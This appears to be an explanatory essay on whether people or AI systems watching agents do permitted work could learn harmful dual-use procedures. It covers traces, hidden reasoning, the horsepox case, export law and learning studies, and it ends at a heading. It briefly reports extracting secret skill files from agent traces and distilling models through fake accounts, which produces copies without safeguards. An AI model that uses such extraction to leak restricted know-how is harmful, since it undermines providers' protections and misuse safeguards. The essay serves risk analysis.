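# When an AI agent's harmless work teaches observers a harmful technique

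## What an AI agent shows while it works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or laboratory software. An agent repairing a broken program, for example, opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages, changes something and tries again. The person who set the task can often follow these steps as they happen or read them afterwards, and sometimes other people and AI systems can too. This matters for safety because some harmless tasks use the same procedures as harmful ones, so someone watching could learn a dangerous technique from work that nobody had reason to refuse. How likely this is depends first on what observers can see.

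### The loop and its record

An AI agent is built around a language model, which on its own can only produce text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and carries out the model's requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), an exploratory study of a research prototype, describes the cycle. Before each call to the model, the agent assembles a context from its standing instructions, the task description and a memory of what has happened so far. The model may then request a tool, which the harness runs, adding the output to the memory. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or the agent reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Coding agents typically follow a pattern called ReAct (for "reason and act"), in which the model alternates between writing out some reasoning and requesting an action.

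The agent uses the result of each action to choose the next one. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, a single task can take dozens of actions, with the agent correcting course along the way.

The record of such a run is its trace. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, write it as a sequence:

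τ = (o₀, (a₀, o₁, Δe₁), (a₁, o₂, Δe₂), …)

Here o₀ is what the agent sees at the start, each a is an action, the o that follows it is the result the agent sees, and Δe is the change the action made in the surrounding files and systems. The formula separates o from Δe because an action can change things that the agent never sees. The formula leaves out reasoning, but *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) includes it, describing an agent's log as a series of triples, each with a thought, an action and a result. The thoughts make up the reasoning trace, in which the model works through the task in words before it acts or answers. Companies treat the reasoning trace very differently from the rest of the log.

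### A program repair, step by step

Luo and colleagues use a small software job as their running example. A program depends on a library, a package of code that other people maintain, and the library has a new release. The agent must get the program working with the new release without changing what the program does. It goes about this in six steps:

1. It runs the program's tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release no longer contains.
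2. It replaces that function with its apparent successor everywhere in the program.
3. A test aimed at the original failure now passes, but the full set of tests turns up a regression: something that used to work has stopped working.
4. It undoes the whole replacement.
5. It adds a compatibility wrapper, a small piece of code that lets the program use the new function while everything else behaves as before.
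6. It runs the aimed test and the full set again, and both pass.

A written answer to the same request could consist of the wrapper and a sentence of explanation, which would be enough for most purposes. The trace also shows that the agent reproduced the failure before it edited anything, and ran the narrow test before the broad one. It shows the agent trying a sweeping replacement, a dead end that was tempting because it passed the first test. Only the full set of tests caught the mistake, and the trace shows the agent going back to a clean state before trying again.

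Luo and colleagues draw a general strategy from this record: reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, move from narrow tests to broad ones, and roll back when something else breaks. They then imagine a second program with different files and a different missing function, where the strategy still works even though the wrapper from the first job is useless.

Luo and colleagues made up that example as an illustration, and nobody measured whether a reader of the trace would learn the strategy. They define competence as expected performance across a range of tasks, so a single run can be evidence of competence but cannot contain it. A trace also isn't reusable knowledge until someone separates the method from file names, one-off details and other residue.

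Real traces are messier still. Bühler and colleagues print seven of the fifteen steps from a run in which an agent had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography. The first command returned more text than the agent could take in, so the agent listed only the titles, and three of them looked generic. Those three references also had odd-looking DOIs, the identifiers that publishers assign to articles. A query to Crossref, a registry of DOIs, returned only approximate matches for them. A web search found nothing usable, and a script for searching Google Scholar failed because a component was missing. The agent then named the three references as fabricated and passed all nine of the task's tests. The answer contains only the three titles, but someone who reads the trace can work out that the verdict rested on strange identifiers and the lack of an exact match, and that none of the lookups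 in the agent's instructions had succeeded. It is debatable whether the agent investigated well or jumped to a conclusion, and observers can learn bad habits from a trace as readily as good ones.

### What products show and what they withhold

People who work with agents have practical reasons to want to see the steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a chat window conveys a result while an agent's interface conveys a process, and users who cannot see the process cannot trust the agent, correct it or learn from it. Learning from the agent is the concern here. For *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed twelve experienced users of coding agents, most of them software engineers, who wanted to know how an agent plans, acts and recovers from trouble. Most reviewed the run after it ended, and some watched live when a task was risky or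 ambiguous. They had little trust in agents' own summaries and preferred a record of observable actions.

Products meet this demand to varying degrees. Geng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Skills Matter* that agent interfaces display tool activity, terminal output and progress, which lets users interrupt or redirect the work. An agent that operates a browser or desktop may also show the screen. GitHub, which hosts software projects, keeps session logs for its Copilot agent that include the agent's "internal reasoning" and the tools it used (GitHub, *Managing agent sessions*). Since March 2026, every change this agent saves to a project has carried a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's computer.

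*AgentClick* (2026) instead describes current agent systems as hiding the run by default and showing users only the final output. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a product can keep a full record without showing it on its ordinary screen. How much a product shows also changes from one version to the next. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had reduced the detail Claude Code shows about which files it reads, searches or modifies.

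The big companies are much stricter about the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A separate model summarizes it, and on newer models even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. The companies do this partly to stop others from copying their models.

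Observers who can't see the agent's reasoning can still guess most of it, at least for a task like the repair above, where they see a sweeping change, a failed test, a rollback and then a narrow change. Anthropic also offers developers short progress notes that some models write between tool calls, and its sample note states the fault the model has found and the edit it is about to make.

A less obvious gap appears when an agent runs a helper script. Bühler and colleagues point out that the trace then records one command, but not the files the script reads or the computers it contacts. They built a monitor outside the agent to record what the agent's own log leaves out. A person trying to learn from the trace would see that a script had run, and perhaps what it returned, but not the technique inside it.

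### Who can watch

An observer is any person or AI system that sees some or all of a trace, whether or not they asked for the task. Observers include the user, the user's coworkers, and readers of published traces, such as the excerpt that Bühler and colleagues printed. By default, GitHub makes the sessions that its agent runs in the cloud visible to anyone with access to the project, which presumably includes strangers if the project is public. Sessions on a user's own machine stay private until the user shares them. People who open a shared session can read the prompts, responses and file changes, but cannot steer the agent.

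AI systems can be observers too. An agent may read another agent's trace while working, though it sometimes sees very little of it. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a helper agent, for example, the main agent receives only a summary at the end. Distillation, in which one AI model is trained on the outputs or traces of another, is a more lasting kind of observation. Luo and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any lasting transfer of know-how between agents, including through saved notes or changed workflows, but they exclude help that disappears when the task ends. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes unauthorised campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect material for distillation, and warns that the resulting models can gain abilities without the original's safeguards.

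Geng and colleagues studied a narrower case. Many agents load skill files, which are reusable packages of written procedures and scripts that help them do a particular kind of task better. Some providers keep these files secret and sell access to the agent. Geng and colleagues had another AI system reconstruct the hidden files from traces of the agent's work on ordinary tasks, without asking for the files' contents. This is an example of leakage, in which an observer infers restricted knowledge from permitted material.

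### Telling, doing, and working in someone's sight

Suppose an upgrade has broken a novice programmer's program. An agent could tell him how to fix it. It could fix it for him, which may leave him no better at repairs. Or it could fix somebody else's program while he watches. He might then be able to fix his own, even though nobody discussed it, because the same strategy works on both. A dual-use procedure is a sequence of steps that serves both a harmless and a harmful purpose. The worry is that someone who watches an agent use one for a harmless purpose could likewise learn to use it for a harmful one.

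Watching an agent work might help observers most when a skill depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words and has usually gained by practice. An experienced programmer, for example, may sense that a fix is too broad well before she can say why. A trace can show where such a fix went wrong and what happened next, which written instructions would probably omit. But reading about someone's recovery from a mistake is not practice, and it would be rash to assume that it gives the reader the programmer's intuition.

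To say that a trace helped someone, one has to say compared with what. Uplift is how much better a person or AI system does with a source of help than with whatever they could otherwise have used:

uplift = success rate with the help − success rate with the best alternative

Suppose novices can repair 60 in 100 programs with manuals and a search engine, and 65 in 100 when they have also read an agent's trace. The trace then adds 5 percentage points. It might add nothing for an expert, or for a novice who has a good textbook or another AI system that explains the method on request. Demonstration-based uplift is the part of the improvement that comes from seeing a task done rather than being told how to do it, so a test for it needs a comparison group that gets the written explanation without the trace.

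The choice of comparison can change the measured uplift a good deal. In the work on skill files, agents that used files reconstructed from traces succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often, on average, than agents with no skill file. But someone who had never seen a trace could still have asked a model to write a skill file from the public description of the task. Geng and colleagues tested that too, and reconstruction from traces did at least as well in nearly every setting. The uplift from watching is the difference in success rate between those two methods, and it is smaller than 6.88 points wherever a file written from the description alone already helps.

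Safeguards against misuse mostly judge requests and answers, but some now check the steps in between. In its automatic mode, Claude Code runs a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, on most actions before the agent takes them, and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier assesses the harm an action might cause when the agent carries it out. It would rightly allow every step of the six-step repair, without taking into account what a bystander might learn from it.

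## The argument that harmless work can teach a harmful technique

The argument that safeguards need to account for what bystanders learn has several steps, any of which may fail. It starts from the difference between a task's purpose and how someone carries it out.

### A harmless purpose and a shared procedure

People usually judge a task by its purpose and its effects. By both measures, a technician who copies a company's files to another machine in case of fire is doing something harmless, though a thief might type the same commands. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) note in *Evasive Intelligence* that uploading to a cloud folder can likewise be a backup or a theft. Whether such steps are harmful depends on who takes them, with whose permission and to what end. A sequence of them that can serve both harmless and harmful ends is a dual-use procedure.

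Taken loosely, this definition covers nearly everything. People who write malicious software test it before they use it, so the testing strategy in the six-step program repair would count as dual-use, and so would typing. Nobody would call either dangerous. The argument is interesting only if the harmful task depends on the shared steps and the person who would misuse them doesn't already know them.

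Biologists have a related term, "dual use research of concern". Imperiale (2018), in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, explains it as research that people do for its potential benefit but whose results others could misuse. When an agent does the work, the result, such as somebody else's repaired program, may be worthless to a wrongdoer, but he might learn the method the agent used to produce it.

### The premises and what can be said against them

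The argument has five premises:

1. Some permitted tasks use a procedure that a harmful task also needs.
2. An agent that does such a task exposes the procedure.
3. An observer can reproduce the procedure from what the agent exposed.
4. The observer can carry the procedure over to the harmful task.
5. The observer could not have got it as easily elsewhere.

The conclusion is that refusing harmful requests does not by itself limit the ability that an agent passes on. A single case in which all five premises held would establish this. Refusals might still prevent most of the harm, since they block the most direct route to it.

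How much the conclusion matters depends on how often all the premises hold together. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 permitted task in 1,000 shares a procedure with a harmful one, and that each of the four later premises holds in half of the remaining cases. Then 1 in 16,000 permitted tasks would pass on a harmful ability (1/1,000 × (1/2)⁴). That could still be a lot of tasks if agents do millions of them, though most would have no observer who wished anyone harm. The real figures are unknown, and each premise faces a serious objection.

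Harmless and harmful tasks may share only their ordinary steps and differ at the step that causes the harm. In that case, an agent that refuses to do the harmful step withholds everything that matters, and someone who watches it do the ordinary steps learns only what any competent worker knows. Answering this objection requires an example of a harmless task that shares the difficult part of a harmful one.

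Even where the overlap is extensive, observers may not be able to see it. A helper script appears in the trace as a single command, and companies hide the raw reasoning, so an observer may see a dozen actions without seeing the rule the agent used to choose them. This objection is weaker for products that show every command and its result, which the users Yan and colleagues interviewed preferred.

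Another objection is that watching a procedure may not be enough to learn it. Most people who have watched a pianist still can't play the piano. When a skill depends on tacit knowledge, a trace may leave out what makes the procedure work. This objection is weaker for AI observers, since Geng and colleagues' agents did better with skill files that another AI system had reconstructed from traces.

Carrying the procedure over to a harmful use is a separate difficulty, because a harmless trace doesn't list its harmful uses. An observer has to notice that the procedure would serve another end and then adapt it to different materials. Someone who can do both may well know enough to have worked out the procedure unaided, and so wouldn't need the trace. But recognizing a good method is often easier than inventing one, just as people can follow mathematical proofs they could never have found. The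 argument is therefore mainly about people who could adapt the procedure after seeing it but couldn't have devised it themselves.

The premise about availability is probably the easiest to attack. If a task is permitted, an explanation of it usually is too, so the observer could ask the agent how to do it, or perhaps find the method in a textbook. If the explanation serves him just as well, watching the agent adds nothing.

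This last objection defeats only the narrower claim that watching the agent is a special danger. If the observer can get the procedure by asking an innocent question, refusing harmful requests still hasn't limited the ability passed on, because the observer learns it from an answer instead of a trace. To test the claim about refusals, we should compare what the observer learns from the agent with what they could have found without it.

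### The locksmith and the passer-by

A locksmith opens a front door for an owner who has lost her key. He has checked that the house is hers, so he is right to take the job. A passer-by stops to watch, and what he can learn depends on when he arrives and what he can see.

Someone who arrives late and sees only the open door learns that a skilled person can open it without the key. That may surprise him, but he is no closer to doing it himself. An agent that returns only its finished answer leaves an observer in roughly this position.

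If he comes sooner, he can watch the locksmith carry out the procedure, but he may be unable to tell which movements mattered or what made the locksmith change approach. A log of an agent's actions is somewhat more helpful because it also records the result of each action, so the observer sees much of what the agent was responding to.

Now suppose the locksmith explains to the owner, as he works, why he is trying one thing before another and what would make him stop. The passer-by no longer has to guess which movements mattered. The explanation should also help the passer-by open other doors, since reasons carry over to a different lock better than movements do. An agent's reasoning trace is the closest equivalent to this explanation.

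Finally, the passer-by may film the whole thing. He can then replay the difficult moments and send the film to people who weren't there. GitHub permanently links similar records, its agent's session logs, to the changes the agent makes, and an AI system could learn from thousands of these logs.

The job, the owner's permission and the open door are the same whether a passer-by learns nothing or goes home with a film of the work, so a rule about which jobs locksmiths may accept cannot separate these cases. They differ in what the passer-by can see, which the locksmith could change by standing in front of the lock.

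The example makes the argument look stronger in one way, because a burglar needs exactly the locksmith's procedure and lacks only the owner's permission. He hardly has to adapt what he sees, whereas most of what agents do is less similar to any crime. The passer-by may also be able to take a course in locksmithing, and then even the film would teach him little. But the example also understates the problem, because the passer-by saw the job by chance. The person who sees an agent's trace usually set the task, and could choose a harmless task in order to learn from the trace.

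### Where this falls among information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), gave risks of this sort a vocabulary. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He then sorts these hazards by the form in which the information travels:

- In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as a blueprint.
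- In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the details.
- In an attention hazard, someone draws notice to a potent possibility that may already be public.
- In a template hazard, someone or something serves as a model that others can imitate.
- In a signaling hazard, an action gives away something about the person who performs it.
- In an evocation hazard, a vivid presentation stirs up states of mind that a dry one would not.

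The open door is an idea hazard. Bostrom remarks that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A trace that includes exact commands may also carry hazardous data. But the template hazard is closest to the worry that observers learn by watching an agent work. Bostrom uses the term for information implicit in a process or a way of organizing work, which a competitor might replicate, and for the way people pick up habits from others without noticing. An observer who absorbs the order in which an agent tries things, and its habit of retreating when something breaks, is learning from a template.

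Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. The relevant kind here is the enemy hazard, in which an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information. His military example is close to the agent's case because a country that improves its tactics also displays them, and its enemy can watch. A company whose rival learns by studying its methods faces an intellectual property hazard instead. AI companies that hide reasoning traces to stop others from copying their models are guarding against this intellectual property hazard, and any protection against misuse is partly a by-product.

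The attention hazard complicates the objection that the knowledge was available anyway. Bostrom argues that further discussion of a public idea can still do harm, because someone looking for a way to do damage has a vast number of possibilities to search, and discussion narrows the search. This seems to apply less to agents' traces than to most publications, because a trace of harmless work doesn't mention the harmful use and so draws no attention to it. Bostrom's typology also only catalogues the hazards, and he expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are.

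### The horsepox dispute

The best-documented dispute over these premises comes from biology. On January 19, 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. A drug company had funded the work as a step toward a new smallpox vaccine. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, notes that horsepox doesn't infect people. But it is related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and variola now legally exists in only two repositories.

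Both sides accepted that the work itself was physically harmless, as Esvelt (2018) notes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. They also agreed that any method for assembling horsepox could be used for variola, as Noyce and Evans (2018), who did the experiments, acknowledge in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. This is therefore a real case in which a harmless task and a harmful one share the difficult part.

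The publisher's committee on dual-use research concluded unanimously that the benefits of publishing the horsepox synthesis outweighed the risks, because the study relied on known methods and gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) called this misleading. It cited several obstacles that the team had been the first to overcome, and Evans's remark to the World Health Organization that the synthesis was "a stark demonstration" that someone could do the same with the smallpox virus. Inglesby likewise argued that publishing the process lowers the technical hurdles. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, thought the concern valid but saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning.

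Noyce and Evans answered that the knowledge was already in print, and that plenty of talented scientists could extract it without a blueprint. They also argued that the work remains hard, because published methods leave out details that experts take for granted, and using the methods takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have.

One answer implies that the knowledge is easy to get, and the other that it is nearly useless. Both can be true if the first is about experts, who don't need the paper, and the second is about amateurs, who can't use it. The same reasoning applies to observers of an agent's trace. The critics were in effect worried about people in between, who are skilled enough to follow a worked example but would have failed without one. Neither side estimated how many such people there are, so it is hard to say who was right.

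Esvelt agreed that anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew of the possibility. But he argued that most people would not have connected earlier work in the field with dangerous viruses until they saw the news coverage of horsepox. He blamed the publicity as much as the paper, so in Bostrom's terms this is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard.

He also suggested two ways to keep most of the work's benefits. The scientists could have reported how well the vaccine candidate worked without mentioning where the virus came from, which would have exposed less of the same work. Other researchers could have advanced the technique on a virus with no especially deadly relative, which would have reduced the overlap with a harmful task. Noyce and Evans preferred regulating products. They argued that attempts to oppose technological advances have failed for centuries, and that the risk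 lies in possessing the pathogen, which Canada and other countries already restrict by law.

The comparison with agents is limited because a scientific paper explains the work so that other specialists can check and repeat it, while an agent's trace is a by-product that may be long, messy and full of dead ends. The horsepox case supports the claim that harmless work can use a procedure that could also cause harm, but it doesn't show whether watching such work teaches more than reading about it.

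### How export law treats looking

American export law can treat looking at something as acquiring the know-how behind it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict what companies may send abroad, including "technology", meaning information for developing, producing or using a product. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can pass to a foreign person (roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident) through conversation, writing, or "visual or other inspection" that reveals it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) treats releasing technology to a foreign national within the United States as an export, and gives "demonstration or oral briefing" as examples of how this might happen. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, accordingly warns its staff about open labs where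 visitors could see controlled technology.

A factory tour can therefore be an export even if everyone on it has innocent intentions. The regulations contain several limits so that not every glance counts as an export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains them.

The inspection must actually reveal the technology. Briefly seeing a piece of equipment is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical access to information that one never looks at. A draft of the rule referred to information "gleaned" through visual inspection. One commenter objected that what a person gleans depends on his ability, which nobody can know or quantify, and proposed "revealed" as more objective. The agency agreed. Its test therefore covers only exposure, whereas uplift depends on what a particular viewer can do with what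 he saw.

Controls on many listed products also cover only the technology "required" for them, meaning the know-how peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that put the product on the list. The agency gives the example of a company that modifies a civil aircraft switch for a military aircraft. The know-how common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional or different know-how falls under the military one. Applied to an agent's work, this reasoning would cover only the know-how peculiar to the harmful result, not general competence, which answers the worry that nearly every procedure is dual-use. It helps little in a case like horsepox, where the know-how shared with harmless work is the hard part.

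Published information is exempt, much as the argument exempts knowledge that an observer could easily have found elsewhere. Posting material on a website open to the public counts as publishing it. One commenter called this a loophole, but the agency kept it. As a result, controlled know-how in a private trace might need a license before a foreign colleague could read it, but the same trace would seem to need none if it were posted on a public page, where far more people could learn from it.

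No regulator appears to have applied the inspection test to an agent's trace. The Commerce Department came closest on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order treated remote access to a model as a "release", although the agency had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Lawfare described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls at the end of June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

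The order concerned the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, based on the 2016 rule, that using a model releases nothing, because the user never sees its code or its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). It also considers a theory that any output could count as technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled product, but notes that the order did not rely on this theory. The theory would apply more naturally to traces, since users read those too.

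Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* maintains that existing law covers model outputs, regardless of who or what wrote them. It cites tests by the Law Reform Institute in which models from four leading American developers answered straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled defense data in at least one category, though nobody built anything to check whether the information was accurate. The article also argues that an answer written for one user is not "published" merely because the model is open to the public. The tests used direct questions, so they don't show what people might learn from watching an agent do permitted work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's later rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with the computing power that data centers supply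 to Chinese and certain other companies.

### If agents do the work, who needs to learn it?

The dispute over the Commerce Department's order suggests an objection to the whole argument. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that what crosses borders when foreigners use an American model is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If people can have a capable agent do a job, they have little reason to learn how to do it themselves. Someone who wants a harmful result would look for an agent willing to produce it rather than study traces of harmless work, which would be slow and unreliable. On this view, safeguards should focus on what agents agree to do, because what people can learn by watching them matters less as agents improve.

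This delegation objection is strong when a wrongdoer can get an equally capable agent without safeguards, because he then has no need to learn the technique. But the argument about harmless work concerns someone whose harmful request the agent has refused. If he has no good substitute for that agent, he must give up or do some of the work himself, and what he learned from permitted tasks might help him. Which situation is more common depends on how far agents without safeguards lag behind those with them.

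Access, unlike learning, can also be revoked. When the Commerce Department's order arrived, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the two models off for everyone. People who had relied on the models to do a job could no longer use them, but they kept anything they had learned from watching them work.

The objection also assumes that the learner is a person who would rather not make the effort to learn. An AI system can learn from another system's traces with little human work, and its owner can then delegate the harmful task to it without learning the technique himself. Learning and delegation are therefore no longer alternatives, because the system he delegates to learned by observing.

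## What people learn by watching an expert or an AI

People may be much worse than AI systems at learning from someone else's work. The argument holds for human observers only if they can reproduce a procedure after seeing an agent carry it out, and then use it for a different purpose. Psychologists have studied both abilities for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Their subjects watched dart throwers, studied algebra or read short stories. More recent research covers programmers, Go players and chess grandmasters, whose work on a screen or a board is closer to what an agent's trace contains.

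### Watching builds confidence faster than skill

In *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), Kardas and O'Brien ran six experiments with 2,225 people to test whether repeatedly watching a skill makes people better at it or only makes them think they are better. In the first, 1,003 people rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes on their first attempt. Those who had watched a video of the trick once gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 7, and those who had watched it 20 times gave an average of 3.91. Other participants read instructions for either 5 or 60 seconds, and the extra time made no significant difference to their confidence.

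The next three experiments compared confidence with performance. Participants watched someone succeed, either once or 20 times, and those who tried the task got one attempt without practice. In the dart experiment, some people predicted their scores and others threw, while in the other two, each person made both a prediction and an attempt.

| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
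|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk, rated by strangers (1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a curve on a trackpad with the directions reversed (0 to 100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Predictions rose significantly in all three tasks, and actual performance in none of them.

Kardas and O'Brien argue that viewers learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. When they cropped the tablecloth video to hide the performer, 20 viewings no longer made people feel they had learned significantly more. In the last experiment, museum visitors watched a juggler 20 times and then held the bowling pins for a minute without juggling them. Holding the pins lowered their estimate of what they had learned from 3.06 to 2.23 out of 7. Writing out an explanation of the juggling barely changed the estimate. But these two experiments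 measured how much people thought they had learned, and nobody checked whether viewers could list the steps correctly.

Everyone in the performance tests had seen the skill at least once, so the results show that 19 more viewings didn't help but don't measure what the first viewing taught. Kardas and O'Brien also acknowledge that repeated watching might help people learn faster once they start to practise.

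Missing the physical feel of a task probably matters less when learning from an agent's trace than when learning darts or wet laboratory work. A command does the same thing whoever types it, so an observer can copy it exactly. Even the tracing game, which people played on a computer, was difficult because of the finger movements. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a reader could repeat a series of commands. They are more useful as a warning that a reader may feel he has learned a technique from traces when he hasn't.

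### Examples that do teach

Demonstrations can teach when someone designs them for learners. The best-known case is the worked example, a problem shown with its step-by-step solution. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students study solved problems, each followed by a similar one to try, while others solved all the problems themselves. The students who studied the solutions later solved problems of the same type faster and with fewer errors, but had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

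Unlike written instructions for throwing darts, the written steps of an algebra solution leave out very little. Sweller and Cooper's students also tried a similar problem straight after each example. A worked example differs from an agent's trace too, because its author has removed the dead ends and everything else a student doesn't need.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a mathematical account of what a good demonstrator adds. Suppose an observer sees a sequence of actions, j, and wants to infer the rule or goal behind it, R. By Bayes' rule, the probability he should give to R is

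P(R | j) = P(j | R) P(R) / Σ P(j | R′) P(R′)

where P(j | R) is the chance that someone simply doing the task under rule R would act this way, and the sum runs over all the rules the observer considers possible. Someone who wants to teach should favour the actions that make P(R | j) high for the true rule. In the model, the probability that a teacher chooses j is proportional to P(R | j)^α, and a larger α means a stronger preference for revealing actions.

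In one of their experiments, 58 people crossed a grid in which orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, meaning that stepping on them lost points. To apply the formula, suppose an observer thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that someone who is only trying to cross the grid steps on orange half the time if it is safe and one time in ten if it is dangerous. An observer who sees them step on it should conclude that orange is safe with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If they go around it, the probability falls from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, even if orange is in fact safe. A teacher who knows orange is safe should therefore step on it deliberately.

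People did much the same. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who knew someone would learn from them detoured through the safe colours, and some went back and forth between those colours. A standard learning algorithm then inferred the rules more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the efficient ones. Because the learner was an algorithm, the size of the benefit for people is unknown.

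An agent that is only trying to complete a task has no reason to attempt something merely because the attempt would be informative, but it may do so by accident. In the six-step program repair, the agent's failed attempt to replace a function showed that a tempting alternative didn't work, which a teacher might have wanted to demonstrate. If better agents make fewer such mistakes, observers could learn less from their traces.

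### Having an AI do the work

Programmers who use AI assistants are in a similar position to an agent's user. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for those who didn't, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

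Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. The four developers who had the assistant do all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who started with questions but ended up delegating averaged 35%, and four who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code averaged 24%. People who asked for explanations did much better. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and three who asked for code with explanations averaged 68%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%.

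Those last two worked almost exactly like the four who delegated everything, except that they asked follow-up questions. This suggests that an explanation, or the effort of asking for one, makes a large difference to what people learn from finished work. But the groups were tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

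This study tested the effect of getting answers from an assistant in a chat window, and participants did not watch an agent work through a task. Shen and Tamkin expected users to learn even less with agents, because people think about a problem while composing questions and an agent needs fewer of them.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an actual agent by having 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, displayed each edit for review and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The students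 who had used the agent did little better than the others, although they started with better code.

Many of them had barely looked at the steps they could see. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all." Seven who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let edits through by sending the next request. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. An observer who wanted to learn a technique would presumably pay closer attention than students who wanted a working game. Balepur and colleagues asked students about the code they had just produced but did not test whether they could build something else.

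Help that reveals part of the answer but no method may teach even less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, some participants could accept a small penalty to learn the position of one object. Between the first and last phases, neither of which offered help, people who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those offered help at a higher penalty and 1.32 for those offered it at a lower one. The statistical evidence for these differences is weak, and accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help tended to improve more.

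*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial with 54 learners that also suggests that practice helps people learn. Two of the three groups had AI tutors that would not give complete solutions, and one of those groups could also write, run and debug code within the lesson. That group improved the most, among both weaker and stronger beginners.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 studies of AI coding assistants and found an average effect on learning close to zero. The estimate was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true effect could be a modest gain or a small loss.

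Most of these trials compare AI help with doing the task oneself, which is a good way to learn, so people who do worse with AI may still have learned a good deal. Shen and Tamkin's AI users correctly answered half the questions about an unfamiliar library, although some of that may reflect what they already knew about programming. Doing the task oneself is a fair baseline for uplift only when the observer could otherwise have practised, as with a technique that is safe to try at home.

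### Go and chess after superhuman programs

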